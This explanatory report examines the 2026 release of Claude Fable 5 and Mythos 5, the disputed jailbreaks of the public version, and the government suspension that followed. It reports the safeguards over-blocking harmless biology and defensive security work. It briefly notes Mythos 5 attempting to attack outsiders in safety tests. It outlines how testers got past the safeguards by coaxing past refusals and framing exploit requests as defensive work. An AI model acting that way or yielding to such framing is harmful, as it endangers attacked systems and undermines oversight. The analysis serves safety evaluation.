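One way to isolate the effect of restricting access is to release the same model to the public and to a vetted group at the same time, then compare the attacks on each version. Anthropic did something close to this on 9 June 2026, when it released one model as Claude Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards, and as Claude Mythos 5 for members of Project Glasswing, with some of those safeguards lifted. Three days later, after a reported jailbreak of the public version, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw both.

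### How the two versions differed

The launch announcement from Anthropic sets out the main differences.

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it at launch | Subscribers and developers generally | Glasswing members |
| Risky cybersecurity requests | Classifiers block them, and a weaker model answers | Safeguards lifted |
| Price for developers | $10 for each million tokens (short pieces of text) sent in, $50 for each million generated | The same |
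| How long Anthropic keeps customers' data | 30 days | 30 days |

The two versions cost the same, so price can't explain any difference in how people attacked them. Anthropic can also remove safeguards one subject at a time. It planned to give selected biologists a version that kept the cybersecurity safeguards but not the biology and chemistry ones.

Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model through distillation. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's earlier weapons classifiers flagged a much smaller share of traffic, but the two rates are hard to compare because the earlier classifiers covered far fewer subjects and a session can contain many exchanges.

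A handover is less frustrating than a refusal because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. It may therefore discourage some of the rewording that Grosse and Ebert found among people after a chatbot refused them.

In its later explanation of the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. Repairing a flaw that someone has already identified in the café owner's booking website is "benign", and Anthropic doesn't intend to block it. Looking for flaws that other models could also find is "low-risk dual use", which Anthropic often allows but blocks in a large fraction of cases. Breaking into the site to test its defences is "high-risk dual use", and writing software that locks the site until she pays a ransom is "prohibited". Fable 5 should refuse to help with either the break-in or the ransom.

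Security professionals break into systems with the owner's permission as part of their job. Vetting can establish at least some of the facts about a user that a classifier can't determine from a request. This is the main argument for letting a Glasswing member do things with Mythos 5 that a stranger can't do with Fable 5.

### The safety margin and its cost

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons for the margin. The classifiers are less likely to miss a harmful request if they only allow requests that look very clearly safe. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since a prompt that gets slightly past the classifiers will usually unlock something probably harmless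 rather than a dangerous capability.

This protection also hinders honest users. Some security staff couldn't get Fable 5 to do basic defensive work on launch day, and the safeguards became a joke among them, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

The margin was even wider in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a person asking about a blood test might get an answer from the weaker model. The company preferred this to delaying the model for weeks or months while it improved one classifier. In August it retrained the classifier and cut biology handovers by about 85% in its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If the requests the new version lets through are harmless, about six in seven of the earlier handovers were unnecessary. Questions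 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, so professional biologists could not yet rely on Fable 5.

### Testing before release and the first jailbreak claim

Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. One outside partner sent the model single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. An external bounty programme ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak.

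The bounty result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Invited testers had spent over 3,000 hours on a prototype of Anthropic's earlier classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, but in the 2025 public test of a more practical version, a participant found one within a week.

The UK institute had only a brief testing period but made progress towards a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In April its testers had found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). Anthropic thought preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive to find that it could catch attackers before they used one widely.

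Shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions. He posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said were the model's hidden instructions. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company argued that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which works on nearly all language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers. It found only general, publicly available information in Fable 5's answers and concluded that some of the other answers had not come from Fable 5.

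Those other answers may have come from Opus 4.8 after a handover, though Anthropic did not say so. The distinction between coaxing a model and defeating its classifiers is fair, because the classifiers are meant to work even when the model doesn't refuse. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and only Anthropic could check its records for which model wrote each answer. Pliny and the company also disagreed about what a jailbreak is. Under the definition in Anthropic's usage policy, getting forbidden output counts as a jailbreak even if a library has the same information, but in its reply the company counted only meaningful help with something dangerous.

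People had much less reason to make a claim like Pliny's about Mythos 5. Its users already had permission to ask about hacking, and a Glasswing member who published screenshots of forbidden answers would have put their company's access to the model at risk.

### The Amazon report

The jailbreak claim that mattered came from Amazon, which had vetted access. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, sells Anthropic's models through a cloud service and was among the first Glasswing members.

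Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the US government, read the Amazon researchers' paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used software with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to look for security problems, and she mentions a refusal only from Fable 5. Fable 5 then helped when they presented the task as routine defensive work. After several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

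The same task therefore required a jailbreak on the public version but apparently not on the restricted one. A count of jailbreaks would include Amazon's result with Fable 5 but not the equivalent help from Mythos, even if both models had given the same answer.

Accounts differ on how the finding reached the White House. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites sources familiar with Amazon who said its chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on 11 June during a call about something else. Officials then encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called officials that night to share its report, and at least five other companies contacted the administration.

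### The suspension of both versions

On Friday 12 June officials tried for hours to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to an administration official quoted by Axios. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was told to take down both versions within 90 minutes because of an unspecified national security threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive that required it to get government approval before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

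Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both versions for everyone. The order restricted who could use the model but did not require the company to change its safeguards. A trusted-access scheme that checks identity documents could have applied at least part of such a rule, but a public service that has little more than a customer's email address and payment details could comply only by shutting down.

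Glasswing members lost Mythos 5 as well, although the Amazon finding concerned safeguards that their version was never meant to have. A company that relies on a restricted model can therefore lose it because of a weakness in the public version.

### The government's case

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the standard set by Mythos. If so, a partial bypass of Fable 5 is more serious than the same bypass of a weaker model. Anthropic had spent two months saying that it could not yet safely offer Mythos-level hacking skills to the public. Once it did offer them, it relied heavily on the classifiers to keep hostile users from using those skills.

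Officials were also dissatisfied with Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Senior officials called the export controls a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), which cites Politico. They regarded Amazon's findings as sufficient proof, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, which also draws on Politico.

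The government also worried about who had access to the restricted version. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. The company named in news reports denied any such ties, and a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. The National Security Agency had reportedly been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

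*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing one unnamed source, that officials imposed the controls partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. This fits the reported concern about the list of vetted users. Officials worried that the public version's safeguards would fail, and about whom Anthropic had allowed to use the restricted version.

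### Anthropic's reply and the experts

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the finding as a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor, already known flaws. Other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. The company argued that if governments recalled models for such weaknesses, no leading developer could release a new one.

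In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company tested eight less capable models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

These tests are good evidence of what the Amazon researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what somebody else might have obtained by the same method. The researchers used known or planted flaws, which weaker models could also find, so the comparison does not show whether Fable 5 would have exposed much harder ones. Finding out would require trying the technique on software with flaws that only a Mythos-level model can detect. Anthropic does not mention such a test in its account.

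The categories the company published in July class exploit development as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 is supposed to block. By that standard, the safeguards failed at least once by allowing the code that exploited a flaw, although that code gave an attacker nothing new.

Moussouris thought there was no real bypass. She argued that defenders need a model that can repair flaws, explain why the repairs matter and test them, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but denied that these models were uniquely good at it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those other public models already posed,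 according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

This agreement is less independent than the number of names suggests. Anthropic chose Moussouris to review the paper, and she noted that her colleagues signed the letter without reading the paper. People who defend computer systems also have a professional interest in keeping the best tools available. Still, they had no obvious reason to play down a real danger to the systems they protect, and outsiders can check their central claim that other models could do the same work.

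Some critics objected to the procedure. Senator Mark Warner accepted that restricting a model's export may sometimes be warranted, but wanted a transparent process with consistent rules. He questioned whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order rested on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed the relevant powers for publicly accessible AI systems.

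### The return and the new classifier

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. The version with fewer safeguards returned first, though only for some of its users. This suggests officials cared about knowing who the users were, but they may also have wanted to give the companies that protect important systems their tool back.

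Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, the company said, the answers might contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. These false alarms partly support Moussouris's prediction that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, though she had also said that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour.

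A flagged request still goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws during Anthropic's tests. A user may therefore get much the same help from this weaker model unless its own safeguards block the request. The new classifier probably does more to stop people extending the technique to harder targets than to prevent the result Amazon reported.

Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, also endorsed the changes in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. Amazon's testers had helped improve the protections, and she believed the new version gave adversaries no significant new capabilities. Amazon had a commercial interest in this conclusion because it was about to start selling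 Fable 5 again.

Moussouris remained critical after the suspension ended. In a later post for Luta Security, she argued that models which limit themselves can be more dangerous than models with no safeguards, because defenders lose help while attackers turn to other systems. She said that Chinese developers who had been copying American models went on copying GPT-5.5 and others during the suspension.

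### How severe was the jailbreak?

The dispute was harder to resolve because the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (no concern) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

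Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. If the capability gain is zero, they rate it CJS-0. Otherwise, the total gives a minimum level, which they can raise but not lower.

The table applies these criteria to the Amazon finding as an illustration, not an official rating. One column shows the result if Anthropic's evidence is correct, and the other shows the result if the same technique could also reveal flaws that weaker models miss.

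| Criterion | What earns a high score | On Anthropic's evidence | If it revealed harder flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Help well beyond existing tools, enough to speed up an expert | Zero, because eight weaker models could do the same | High |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Not needed | Moderate or high, since it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | Little effort or skill needed to turn the technique into an attack | Not needed | Low or moderate, because the researchers had to do several steps by hand |
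| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Not needed | High, because the requests resembled ordinary work |
| Result | | CJS-0 | Well above CJS-0 |

The finding's rating depends almost entirely on capability gain, so Anthropic and the government could agree on every other criterion and still put it at opposite ends of the scale. With the framework, they would at least have known to test whether the technique could extract anything that weaker models can't provide.

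Anthropic illustrates the criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been severe, but today it would not help an attacker because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The Amazon researchers' flaws were also already known, so they resemble the later case.

Measuring a jailbreak's severity against existing tools makes sense for a developer deciding what to fix first, but the same jailbreak gets a lower score as freely available models improve, even though attackers have become more capable overall. A government responsible for protecting banks and power grids may care more about the overall danger than about how much one company adds to it.

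Reviewers can raise a score if a jailbreak has no near-term fix. Moussouris believed the Amazon finding had no such fix but considered it harmless, so a reviewer who agreed with her on both points could overrate it by applying this rule. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks would rate CJS-4, the top of the scale.

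Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws, so that researchers could submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The company planned to have a team monitor the main reporting channels at all hours. Under the proposed framework, it would begin countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak in the most severe class.

### Access and safeguards changed together

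A proper experiment would need four versions of the model: public and vetted, each with and without the safeguards. Anthropic released only two of these, the public version with safeguards and the vetted version without them. If outsiders report ten jailbreaks of Fable 5 and none of Mythos 5, the reason could be that Mythos 5 has fewer users or that it has no safeguards to bypass.

The planned biology programme would supply one of the missing combinations: vetted users who still have the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could then compare how often they and the public tried to get past those safeguards. But a low count among the programme's members might only reflect that biologists have less reason than most people to ask for help with hacking.

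People also watch the public version more closely. Anyone with a subscription can test Fable 5 and publish the results, and since July researchers have had a dedicated place to report problems. Vetted customers may have commercial reasons not to disclose the problems they find. A rise in reported jailbreaks could therefore mean that Fable 5 had become less secure, or only that more people were looking for jailbreaks and reporting them. The version released in June was available for less than four days before the suspension, which is far too short to estimate a rate of jailbreaks.

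Anthropic is better placed to make the comparison because it keeps 30 days of data for both versions. It could count attempts per user, including the many that fail and go unreported. Its later public models have similar oversight. Fable 5.1, released in September, has additional rules on data retention, safety review and access that apply wherever a customer buys it, according to AWS (2026).

A count of jailbreaks would also leave out misbehaviour that no user prompted, such as Mythos 5's attempts to attack outsiders in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests.

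### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in stages. In late June, at the Trump administration's request, it limited the model to roughly 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name the customers, and it objected to this kind of government process becoming permanent. In July it opened the model to the public.

OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold. But OpenAI acknowledged that people might combine Sol with other tools in ways the company had not foreseen, and gave this as a reason for stronger safeguards and a gradual release.

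A staged release can separate the effect of wider access from the effect of safeguards if the provider keeps the safeguards unchanged when it opens the model to the public. An increase in jailbreaks would then have to come from the new users, greater publicity or the extra time people had to practise. If the provider strengthens the safeguards at the same time, the two effects can't be separated, which is also the problem with comparing Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

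In either case, the number of people probing the model would differ greatly. Suppose that each of the 20 customers let 50 employees use Sol, and that one user in 10,000 probes each week, as assumed earlier. The preview would have had 1,000 users and would probably have gone several weeks without anyone probing the model. If one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users then tried Sol, 1,200 of them would probe it every week. A preview without probing would therefore offer little reassurance about a public release. The preview's main security benefit is that it gives the customers time to repair their own systems and the provider time to run tests.

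OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is closer to Anthropic's arrangement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the model as the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while OpenAI planned to offer looser safeguards through its Daybreak programme. Because the two versions again differ in both access and safeguards, a difference in reported jailbreaks would be just as hard to interpret.

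The lower Daybreak tier might provide a better comparison. Its members have passed an identity check, but they get no reduction in refusals from OpenAI's most capable general models. If that rule applies to Astra, they use it under the same safeguards as the public. Unlike the biologists in Anthropic's programme, they also have regular reasons to ask about hacking. OpenAI could compare how often each group tries again after a refusal, though it would still have to work out which vetted users were only trying to do their jobs.
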